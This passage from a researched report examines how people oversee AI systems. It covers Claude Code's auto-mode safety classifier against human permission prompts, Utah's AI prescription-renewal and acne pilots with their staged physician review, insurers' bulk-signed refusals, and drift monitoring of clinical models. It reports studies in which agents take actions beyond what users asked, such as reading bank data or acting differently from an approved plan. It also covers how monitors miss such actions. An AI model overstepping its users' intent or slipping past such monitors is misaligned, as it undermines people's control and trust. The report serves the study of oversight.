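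The quick first pass alone missed only 6.6% of the unwanted actions, but it blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, which would have interrupted developers often. The second pass, which reconsidered the flagged cases, cut these false alarms by about 95% but let more than twice as many unwanted actions through.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't mention overwriting the shared history. Anthropic says auto mode is a big improvement for people who had switched off prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reads each prompt carefully.

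OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of test cases in which an agent had overstepped. Those cases were synthetic, so the result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's. The reviewer never examines what an agent does inside the sandbox.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence that the classifier is safer than typical human approval comes from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a specially built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

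The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. From the published figures it is possible to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Asking the testers to approve every command the classifier passed would therefore have added very little protection, while bringing back all the prompts.

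Testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, but testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, and Anthropic does not report a comparison that rules this out.

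The company sells the product it was testing, chose the commands, and benefits if customers let agents run for longer. The testers had no files of their own to lose. A developer on her own project would probably be more careful, and she would know which folder mattered. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that these differences may not explain all of it, but the human figure shouldn't be taken as the rate for developers at work.

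The published results also leave out how many harmless commands the testers refused, so they don't give a full comparison of errors. The experiment tested only one kind of prompt, and people might do much better if the prompt explained what the command would delete.

A smaller independent study found people far more effective. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or announcing the trip publicly. Participants who had to decide on each action separately stopped 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

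Participants in Yan's study had an easier task in some ways than a tester at Anthropic, who had to notice a single bad command in a long run of good ones. The study had only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and more than a third concerned something out of bounds. The unwanted actions were also milder, and some participants may have liked them. Most, for example, were happy for the agent to phone the airport to confirm the flight.

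In a second group, a model screened the actions first. It let eight through and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that overstepped. Participants had the final say, and they stopped only 53.9% of the overstepping actions. Claude Code avoids this weakness by having the classifier block an action itself and involving the user afterwards.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will have more serious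 accidents simply because they involve more dangerous work.

### Plans and single actions

Claude Code users can also approve plans. In plan mode, the agent reads the project and proposes a plan, but normally can't edit the code until the user agrees. The user can approve the plan and let auto mode handle the steps, approve it but check each edit, or send it back with comments. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single actions.

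One explanation is that people have more to contribute to a plan. In the 400,000 sessions in Anthropic's June study, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A developer who wants the discount applied before tax can see from a plan that the agent has misunderstood her, but she can't see that from a prompt to run a test. She also sees the plan before the work starts, when it is easier to change direction.

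Plans can also reveal dangers that no single step shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that judging an action may require information from outside it. Suppose an agent copies customer records into a report and later emails the report to a supplier. Each step might look ordinary in its own approval prompt, but a plan that lists both gives the user a chance to object.

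However, the 39% figure isn't evidence that people catch more dangers in plans. Sending a plan back is a normal way to refine it, so many rejections must be about taste or missing detail. Nobody planted dangerous steps in plans to test whether users would catch them. A good plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another. The steps still need checking, and the classifier is better suited to that than a person answering their sixtieth prompt.

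Some individual actions are still worth having a person review. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. At the healthcare company Garner Health, Evan Magnussen set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Zhou at Nuro goes back to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf. Both were guarding their relationships with colleagues, which a classifier that checks for deleted files and leaked data may not protect.

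Keeping approval for a few important actions should also leave people with more attention for each. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports this, but only in a simulation, where sending more actions to a reviewer who tires can make the outcome less safe. Yan's experiment gives a reason for doubt. A third group of participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. They got about 11 prompts each instead of 18, and approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. The comparison is imperfect, because people who had forbidden a kind of action never saw a prompt for it. Still, fewer prompts did not make these participants stricter. They may have felt that they had already done the careful part by setting the rules.

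## Approval in medicine: prescriptions, orders and insurance decisions

In medicine, the law requires human approval. Software can warn a doctor that two drugs interact, suggest a dose or fill in an order for a blood test, but the pharmacy or laboratory acts only after a licensed clinician signs. This approval step is harder to remove than a coding agent's permission prompts, which a developer can switch off in a moment, because a company that wants its AI to prescribe without a doctor's signature needs a regulator to waive rules. Utah was the first US state to do so, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

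A clinician's signature on a prescription has never guaranteed a careful review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says requests to renew long-term prescriptions often join a queue, where a covering clinician approves them with little attention to recent test results. Utah pharmacists can also give emergency refills of many drugs without asking the prescriber. An AI that renews prescriptions is an alternative to these routines more than to a full consultation.

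### Five levels of clinical autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a scale for how much authority a clinical AI system has. The level names below come from the paper, and the examples apply the scale to systems in this section.

| Level | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Presents information | Listing a patient's past prescriptions |
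| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends something | Warning that two drugs interact |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that waits for a person's authorisation | Utah's AI prescriptions while a doctor approves each one |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits without a person authorising each case | The same prescriptions once doctors review them only afterwards |
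| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care and adapts as it goes | Neither of the Utah pilots described here |

A level applies to a particular task and action, so one product can have several levels. A chatbot may be at A1 when it discusses symptoms and at A3 when it renews a prescription.

At A2 the software produces an order that is ready to carry out, so a careless click can have consequences. Liu and Liu therefore require the authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. At A3 the software acts without anyone authorising the action at the time. The X-ray software that reports normal images without a radiologist already operates at this level.

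Liu and Liu propose that each system's owner write down what the system may do and under what conditions, and support any grant of authority with evidence from the place where the system will work. They say the owner should reduce or suspend that authority if the conditions stop holding. They treat greater autonomy as optional and think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks. Their examples illustrate how to classify systems but don't show that delegation is safe.

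### Doctronic's renewals

Doctronic, a company with a medical chatbot, signed an agreement with Utah in October 2025. Its AI can renew a prescription that a clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes the company's plan for handling a request:

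1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. The chatbot asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.
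4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system sends the renewal to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. If they conflict or suggest a complication, a doctor decides.

The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist can refer any renewal to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The plan phased out the doctor's approval. A doctor would review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy (A2). For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review every decision afterwards (A3), and from then on they would check 5–10% of renewals each month (also A3).

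The permitted list has about 190 common drugs, including blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants and contraceptives. It leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Utah has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and the sedative butalbital.

### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health's system, which began a one-year pilot in October 2026, makes the diagnosis itself and issues the first prescription, whereas a renewal relies on a clinician's earlier diagnosis. Adults in Utah send photographs of their face and answer set questions, and the system chooses from treatments approved in advance. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

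Nolla's limits are much tighter than Doctronic's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page lists tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, all applied to the skin, as examples of what Nolla can prescribe. The system may not order oral drugs, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne treatment. It must automatically block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne, organ impairment or another reason to avoid the treatment. Patients can request a free consultation with a doctor at any hour.

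Under Nolla's announced schedule, a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) adds that the reviews in the middle stage are daily. The state's page describes a stricter arrangement for pilots of this kind.

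| | Nolla's announced schedule | The state's description |
|---|---|---|
| Before a prescription goes out | One physician approves it | Two independent physicians approve it |
| Next stage | Daily reviews afterwards | Weekly reviews afterwards |
| Long-term checks | A weekly sample | A monthly sample of at least 10%, plus every reported harm or disagreement |
| What allows the move to the next stage | The number of patients | At least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed hard stops across hundreds of cases |

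The last row matters most. A schedule based on patient numbers would loosen oversight after 100 patients regardless of how the system had performed, whereas the state, according to its page, requires evidence and stops a company that misses its target. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a stage with 100 patients can hardly supply hundreds of cases.

Under both, advance approval by a doctor ends all at once after the 100th patient, and the 101st patient's prescription goes straight to the pharmacy. The daily check that follows is still useful for acne cream, since a doctor who finds a mistake the next day can stop the treatment after one or two applications. It would protect patients less well from a drug that can do serious harm with the first dose.

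After a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event, the state requires the company to tell regulators within 24 hours and return to having physicians review every prescription.

### What 100 clean cases prove

Suppose a share *p* of the AI's prescriptions is wrong, and a doctor who never misses a mistake checks *n* independent cases. The chance that she finds no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%, and any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

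| Cases checked, no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of a clean record if 1 in 100 is wrong | Chance of a clean record if 1 in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, before the gate goes) | 3% | 37% | 90% |
| 250 (Doctronic, first phase) | 1.2% | 8% | 78% |
| 500 (Nolla, before sampling starts) | 0.6% | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, before sampling starts) | 0.24% | Nearly zero | 29% |

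A run of 100 prescriptions without an error would rule out a system that gets one in ten wrong, but not one that gets one in 100 wrong. That much assurance may be enough for acne creams, but an error rate of 3% would be alarming for a blood thinner.

In practice, doctors will probably disagree with some recommendations. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, which suggests up to four disagreements among the first 100 patients. If all four were errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 9%. If the doctor notices only half of the mistakes, 100 cases without a detected error would be compatible with an error rate of 6%.

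The formula assumes that cases are independent, but software tends to repeat its mistakes. If the software handles one drug badly, it may do so for every patient who takes that drug, and checking a sample without the drug won't reveal the problem. Doctronic's original first phase spread 250 cases over about 190 drugs, an average of little more than one each. Utah later changed the rule so that each group of drugs moves forward only after 250 prescriptions in that group. This is an improvement, but a group can still contain a rarely prescribed drug that almost nobody has checked.

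Hard stops raise a similar difficulty. If 300 patients use the system and only 15 of them should trigger a hard stop, the system could catch all 15 and still have a true miss rate of up to about 18%.

Once doctors check only a sample of prescriptions, they miss most mistakes. Suppose they examine a random 10% of a month's prescriptions and find no errors. If *k* prescriptions were wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 0.9ᵏ, which stays above 5% until *k* reaches 29. A clean check is therefore compatible with as many as 28 wrong prescriptions that month, whether the company issued 1,000 or 50,000. With the 5% sample that Doctronic's agreement allows, the number is about 58. At larger volumes, these errors are a smaller share of all prescriptions, but the same number of patients could be affected.

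### The first results

Doctronic's published results cover its first five months, when a doctor still approved every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information on the other 9%, which a second doctor then reviewed. The figure rose to 97% when a renewal was counted as appropriate if either doctor accepted it.

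The second figure is biased in the system's favor because a second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had hesitated. This review could turn disagreement into agreement but not the reverse. Both doctors also relied on information the AI had collected, so if the chatbot failed to ask about a symptom, the doctors and the AI could all agree and be wrong. The doctors worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, though Utah has started an independent review.

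A disagreement between the AI and a reviewer does not always mean the AI was wrong. According to slides the State of Utah prepared for the medical board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and the disputed cases generally carried mild risks, so the 91% agreement rate may be close to what a human colleague would achieve. Before the launch, Doctronic had presented an analysis in which its treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Medical Economics (2026) reports that this analysis helped inform the state's decision, but it was weak evidence for the pilot because urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term drugs.

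Utah set stricter terms for another company, Legion Health, whose agreement with the state covers psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce requires an agreement rate above 98% on the first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000 before review loosens to monthly sampling. Doctronic's results would miss the first threshold even on the more generous count. Doctronic's own agreement with the state, as first signed, listed physician agreement as a benchmark but set no minimum rate.

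When Doctronic's AI referred a case for clinical reasons, doctors thought it was right in 69% of cases and too cautious in 31%. The state regards excess caution as a good sign. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. This would spare some patients a needless consultation, but the doctors' checks of the cautious version would be a poor guide to how often a less cautious one renews a drug it shouldn't.

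About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. A doctor was approving every renewal, so this is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone. Outside testers who attacked the system had found potential weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had no strong evidence of benefit yet, because it planned to measure most outcomes in the later phases.

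### Physicians' objections

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued on clinical grounds that a refill is a medical decision, in which someone should consider whether the dose still suits the patient, whether side effects have appeared and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without this review could spend months or years on a treatment that is no longer right for them.

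State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they replied that practising doctors had vetted the plan, that the AI asks the questions a doctor would ask, and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They also noted that the board's role is advisory. The physician's approval answered the worry about patients' safety as of that April, but the board was objecting to a programme designed to remove that physician.

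In May the state addressed a more specific criticism, that the AI lacks the patient's medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it does not reliably include blood tests, blood pressure readings or notes that a hospital recently stopped a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that many human prescribers also lack the full record, and that requiring it would exclude people without a regular doctor, by one estimate 22% of Utah's adults. The office also considered the harm that results when people stop taking their medicine, which researchers have linked to about 125,000 US deaths a year. The pilot would need to produce evidence that it reduces that harm.

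The office conceded that an emergency doctor without the patient's records can at least examine the patient, and that past results matter most in long-term illness. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason when they decline.

The memo argued that a stricter rule would add little because the list of drugs already excluded those for which records matter most. But it also proposed requiring recent laboratory results before renewals of three drugs that prevent blood clots, and a blood test for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone. The critics seem to have been right about the missing information, at least for those drugs.

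The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, has also set conditions. In January its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that the association's October framework for AI agents requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence and uses four questions to guide decisions on liability and licensing. This leaves room for delegation, and Utah's pilots follow the same principle, so the dispute is largely about how much evidence is enough.

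In *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, Mesko (2026) would require clinical studies that compare AI prescribing with ordinary practice on errors, side effects and patients' health. The agreement rates that Utah collects cannot replace such studies, because they measure only whether doctors would have made the same choice, not whether the patients did well or how often a busy clinic would have made a mistake.

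### The name on the prescription

Every prescription in the Utah pilots carries a licensed physician's name, even when no physician has seen it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy presents this as a guarantee that someone is accountable. Companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside their own money, and patients can still sue.

Under Doctronic's agreement as first signed, the state's licensing division promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of AI renewals, as long as the doctor didn't deal directly with the patient or another provider. However, the office says on its public page that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched". Unless the state has since changed the agreement, these two statements are hard to reconcile. Some protection is reasonable, because the doctor has no power over a renewal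 she never sees, but it means that her name on the label gives patients less assurance than they would assume.

Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the state called for the malpractice waiver to be removed and for the cap not to apply to claims over AI renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from using its terms to limit liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output, and requires it to submit those terms for review before launch.

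Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is unresolved whether the software in Nolla's pilot is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

### When the signature refuses payment

Health insurers also rely on a clinician's signature. A signature on a prescription protects the patient from a harmful treatment, while one on an insurer's refusal is meant to protect the patient from wrongly losing treatment or the money to pay for it.

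In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US insurer, could refuse claims without opening the patients' files. A program compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and sent the mismatches to the doctors, who could sign refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report, describing the program as simple sorting software rather than AI. It also said that nobody had lost care, because the reviews took place after treatment. Patients whose claims were refused could still have to pay for that treatment themselves.

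Cigna's process was formally A2, because a doctor signed every refusal. But signing in bulk is neither informed nor specific to the case, so in practice the process was much closer to A3, without the limits and evidence that Liu and Liu would require. Cigna's program followed fixed rules, but a more accurate machine learning system would not have made the signatures more meaningful.

In January 2026, Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a pilot called WISeR in six states (Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington). Technology companies use AI to help check whether selected procedures, such as knee arthroscopy for arthritis, meet Medicare's conditions for payment. The federal agency that runs Medicare promised that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make any final decision to refuse payment.

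That rule requires human review where a mistake is most likely to hurt the patient, and lets software speed up approvals. But the companies earn a share of Medicare's savings, so the clinicians who must confirm each refusal work for businesses that can profit from refusals. Sterz and colleagues would count this as a threat to the overseer's intentions, even though the clinician has full power to decline to confirm a refusal.

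Patients and their families have described decisions in which the clinician seemed to make no difference. In a 2023 lawsuit, the families of two people insured through UnitedHealth's private Medicare plans alleged that a program called nH Predict led the company to stop paying for care their doctors considered necessary. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. His family paid for about a year of nursing-home care after his coverage ended. UnitedHealth replied that the program only helps plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

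Both accounts could be true. A clinician may sign every refusal, as the official rule requires, and still follow the software's prediction each time. The families also alleged that about nine in ten appealed refusals were overturned. Few patients appeal, and those who do may have the strongest cases, so this figure can't be taken as the error rate for all refusals. An insurer could provide better evidence by recording how long its clinicians spend on each case and how often they overrule the software, and by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

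## Monitoring: from watching single cases to watching whole systems

An insurer could monitor its software by recording how often clinicians overrule it. A hospital could count the cancers its X-ray model missed last year, and a software company could count how often it had to undo its agents' changes. A radiologist who notices one missed fracture can't tell whether the miss was an isolated error or the model has been missing fractures since the hospital replaced its scanner, but a year's records might show which.

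### What people watch

A hospital with a chest X-ray model can watch five things, each with its own blind spot.

| What the hospital watches | A possible warning sign | When it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More images come from a portable scanner | At once | A change in what the images mean for patients' health |
| Outputs | The model flags 15% of X-rays instead of 10% | At once | Whether the extra flags are right |
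| Outcomes | Later scans reveal more missed disease | Days to years later | Patients who never come back |
| Overrides | Radiologists reject more of the model's marks | The same day | Errors that radiologists accept |
| Complaints | A doctor reports that the model overlooks rib fractures | When someone takes the trouble | Faults that nobody has noticed |

Outcomes are the best available check on whether a model is right, but treatment can distort them. If a model warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and a nurse acts in time, the patient stays well and the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

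As with coding agents, fewer overrides can mean either a better model or less careful radiologists. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a paper on software for reading prostate biopsies, recommends recording whether the pathologist changed her diagnosis after seeing the AI's, and why she accepted or rejected it. Such records would help distinguish between the two explanations, but they would add work to every case.

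Averages can also hide a serious local failure. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that a system may stay accurate overall while it gets worse at one hospital, on one generation of equipment or for one group of patients. Suppose a model is 90% accurate everywhere, then drops to 60% at a clinic that supplies a tenth of its patients. Its overall accuracy falls only to 87%, which could be mistaken for normal monthly variation.

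Monitoring becomes harder when no doctor reads the cases. Radiology departments traditionally look for errors by comparing one reader's report with another's. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that this comparison is lost when software issues normal reports on its own, as ChestLink can. It suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software called normal. Waiting for reports of harm would probably not be enough, because hospitals report few of the problems that medical devices cause.

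Individual clinicians can run a small version of the same check. For software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes, *Beyond Time Saved* proposes that the doctor write a brief version of about one note in 20 before reading the AI's. Comparing the two can expose omissions that look harmless in any single note, such as a patient's worries about home. Writing first also restores the order required by the first mammography software, with the doctor's own judgment before the computer's.

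### When a change becomes an alarm

People have to decide in advance how large a change should raise an alarm. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* suggests several triggers for heart disease models, including more false positives, clinically important missed cases and worse calibration. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match actual rates, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% develop the disease.

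Random variation makes these triggers hard to set. If a model normally catches 80% of cases of a disease and the hospital sees 20 cases each month, the model will miss four in an average month, but two or six would be unremarkable. If its sensitivity fell to 70%, it would miss six on average, so one month's figures could hardly reveal the change. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 model whose performance varied between 0.66 and 0.74 over 19 weeks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Someone who compared only the best and worst periods might have reported either an improvement or a decline.

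A more sensitive trigger detects real problems sooner but also produces more false alarms. A hospital that tracks ten measures every week for each of 17 models makes 170 checks a week. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, staff will investigate nearly 90 false alarms a year. They may then assume that every alarm is false, much as developers come to approve permission prompts without reading them.

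An alarm is useful only if it reaches someone who has to act on it. *Healthcare AI Governance Needs Post-Launch Control* recommends a named owner for each tool and a visible way for clinicians to raise concerns, so that problems are not missed because each department assumes another is responsible. The owner might find a broken data feed, adjust the model's threshold, restrict the tool to certain patients or ask the vendor for a correction. The owner also needs to know which version was running when the problem began.

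### How to measure drift

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists changes in patients, clinical practice, devices and coding systems among the causes of drift. The population stability index, or PSI, which lenders have long used to check credit-scoring models, measures one part of it. An analyst sorts people into groups and compares each group's share now with its share when the model was built:

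PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Here Σ means adding up the results for all the groups, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose half of a hospital's patients used to be under 65, and now 60% are.

- For patients under 65, the result is (0.60 − 0.50) × ln(0.60/0.50), or about 0.018.
- For patients aged 65 and over, it is (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40/0.50), or about 0.022.

The PSI is therefore about 0.04. Growing and shrinking groups both add to the total, so they can't cancel out. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher is a large shift. A change from 50/50 to 60/40 would count as small, and the shares would have to reach about 66/34 to pass 0.1.

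These thresholds are only conventions, and they do not depend on the number of patients. With ten groups and only 100 recent patients, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09, even if the original sample is very large. With 100,000 patients, a PSI of 0.04 almost certainly reflects a real change, though the change may not matter.

A more basic limitation of the index is that it measures patients' characteristics or the model's predictions, but not whether those predictions are correct. In the following hypothetical example, a new strain of a disease begins to infect people whom the model rates as low-risk.

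| Among 1,000 patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the model flags | 500 | 500 |
| Flagged patients who have the disease | 400 | 300 |
| Unflagged patients who have the disease | 50 | 150 |
| Correct predictions | 850 | 650 |

Accuracy falls from 85% to 65%, and the model misses three times as many sick patients. Yet it still flags half of the patients, so the population stability index (PSI) for its outputs is zero. The number of sick patients also stays the same, so someone has to compare each patient's prediction with their diagnosis to find the problem.

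A PSI can also miss changes in how characteristics combine. If half of the patients are old and half take a certain drug, the index for each characteristic stays at zero even if the drug moves entirely from older patients to younger ones. It can raise a false alarm too, such as when a hospital starts to see more young patients but the model works just as well for them. Its advantage is speed, because an analyst can calculate it immediately, whereas the diagnoses may take months.

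### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, which supplies many US hospitals with electronic health record software, offered them a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although few outsiders had checked it. The model seems to have performed poorly from the start, so no drift measure would have found the fault. The case persuaded many hospitals to test models on their own patients.

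Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published such a check in 2021. They applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays and measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

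The model was less useful in practice than one would expect from that number. At the alert threshold they studied, it flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. About one in eight of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Doctors had already recognised sepsis in many of the patients the model caught. Only 183 patients with sepsis triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics promptly, so the model could have helped at most about 7% of those with sepsis.

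*Moving beyond the benchmarks* presents the gap as a result of testing a model on a different population from the one it will serve. That is a likely cause, but perhaps not the only one, since researchers can also differ on how to define sepsis and how early a warning must come to count. The study covered one health system, and other hospitals may have had better results.

Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. This is a reasonable defence of the software, but it also supports local checks, because a hospital can't know how to tune a model it hasn't tested. In 2022 Epic revised the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

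Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, counts the case among four examples of an "accountability vacuum", in which the duties to validate, monitor and correct a system are not clearly assigned or carried out. A hospital may assume that the vendor has tested the model, while the vendor expects the hospital to adjust it.

### How many hospitals test their models

Surveys suggest that most US hospitals now test at least some of their models on their own patients. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) draws on a national survey in which 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI in 2024. The table covers only the hospitals that reported using it, and some totals differ by a point because of rounding.

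| Type of check | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Only some or a few models, 2024 | Any models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 11% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 17% | 74% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58% | 20% | 79% |

The share of hospitals doing any testing barely changed between the two years, but hospitals that already tested some of their models began to test most of them.

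Writers who quote these surveys often don't distinguish between hospitals that checked most of their models and hospitals that checked any. MedTech Dive, reporting on a 2025 study in Health Affairs that used the 2023 data, says 61% of hospitals tested for accuracy and 44% for bias, which closely match the shares that tested all or most of their models. Similarly, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that only 58.1% of hospitals monitored their models after launch in 2024, but another fifth monitored some of their models.

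The figures may still make the hospitals look better than they are. About half of the hospitals invited in 2024 responded, and each response came from the person who knew most about the hospital's technology, usually the chief information officer. Even so, 18% did not know whether anyone monitored the models after launch, while only about 3% said that nobody did. If the best-informed person can't say whether monitoring happens, it probably has little influence on decisions about the model.

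Respondents could also count tests on data from their wider health system, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which used the same kind of question, so a small rural hospital might answer yes because its parent company tested the model in a city. The survey doesn't measure how good the monitoring is, so a yearly glance at a chart could count the same as a weekly comparison with diagnoses.

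Small, rural and independent hospitals are less likely to have predictive AI, and Chang and colleagues found that the smaller and rural ones that do have it are also less likely to test it. They often have fewer patients to provide data and fewer staff to analyse it. Shared programmes may help. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* describes one, the American College of Radiology's Assess-AI, which supports monitoring of how algorithms perform in use.

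Even well-resourced hospitals are still learning how to monitor their algorithms. The Mayo Clinic has deployed 17 in-house algorithms in its radiology practice since 2019, but Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) write in *State of the AI* that the team increased its focus on monitoring only recently and found few published accounts of practical experience. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* reviewed 39 sources on the subject. About a third were opinion pieces or narrative reviews, another third were simulations, and the one guideline gave limited advice on what to measure. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review published in July 2026, also found little direct evidence from live systems, and most of that evidence came from radiology and rich countries.

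Yesil's November 2026 report, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, appears to contradict the surveys. It describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, none of which reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch, though nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent", which overstates the finding. Researchers may have left later monitoring out of their papers or published before it began. A hospital can also have analysts track a model's accuracy without giving clinicians a formal role, in which case the review and the surveys could both be right.

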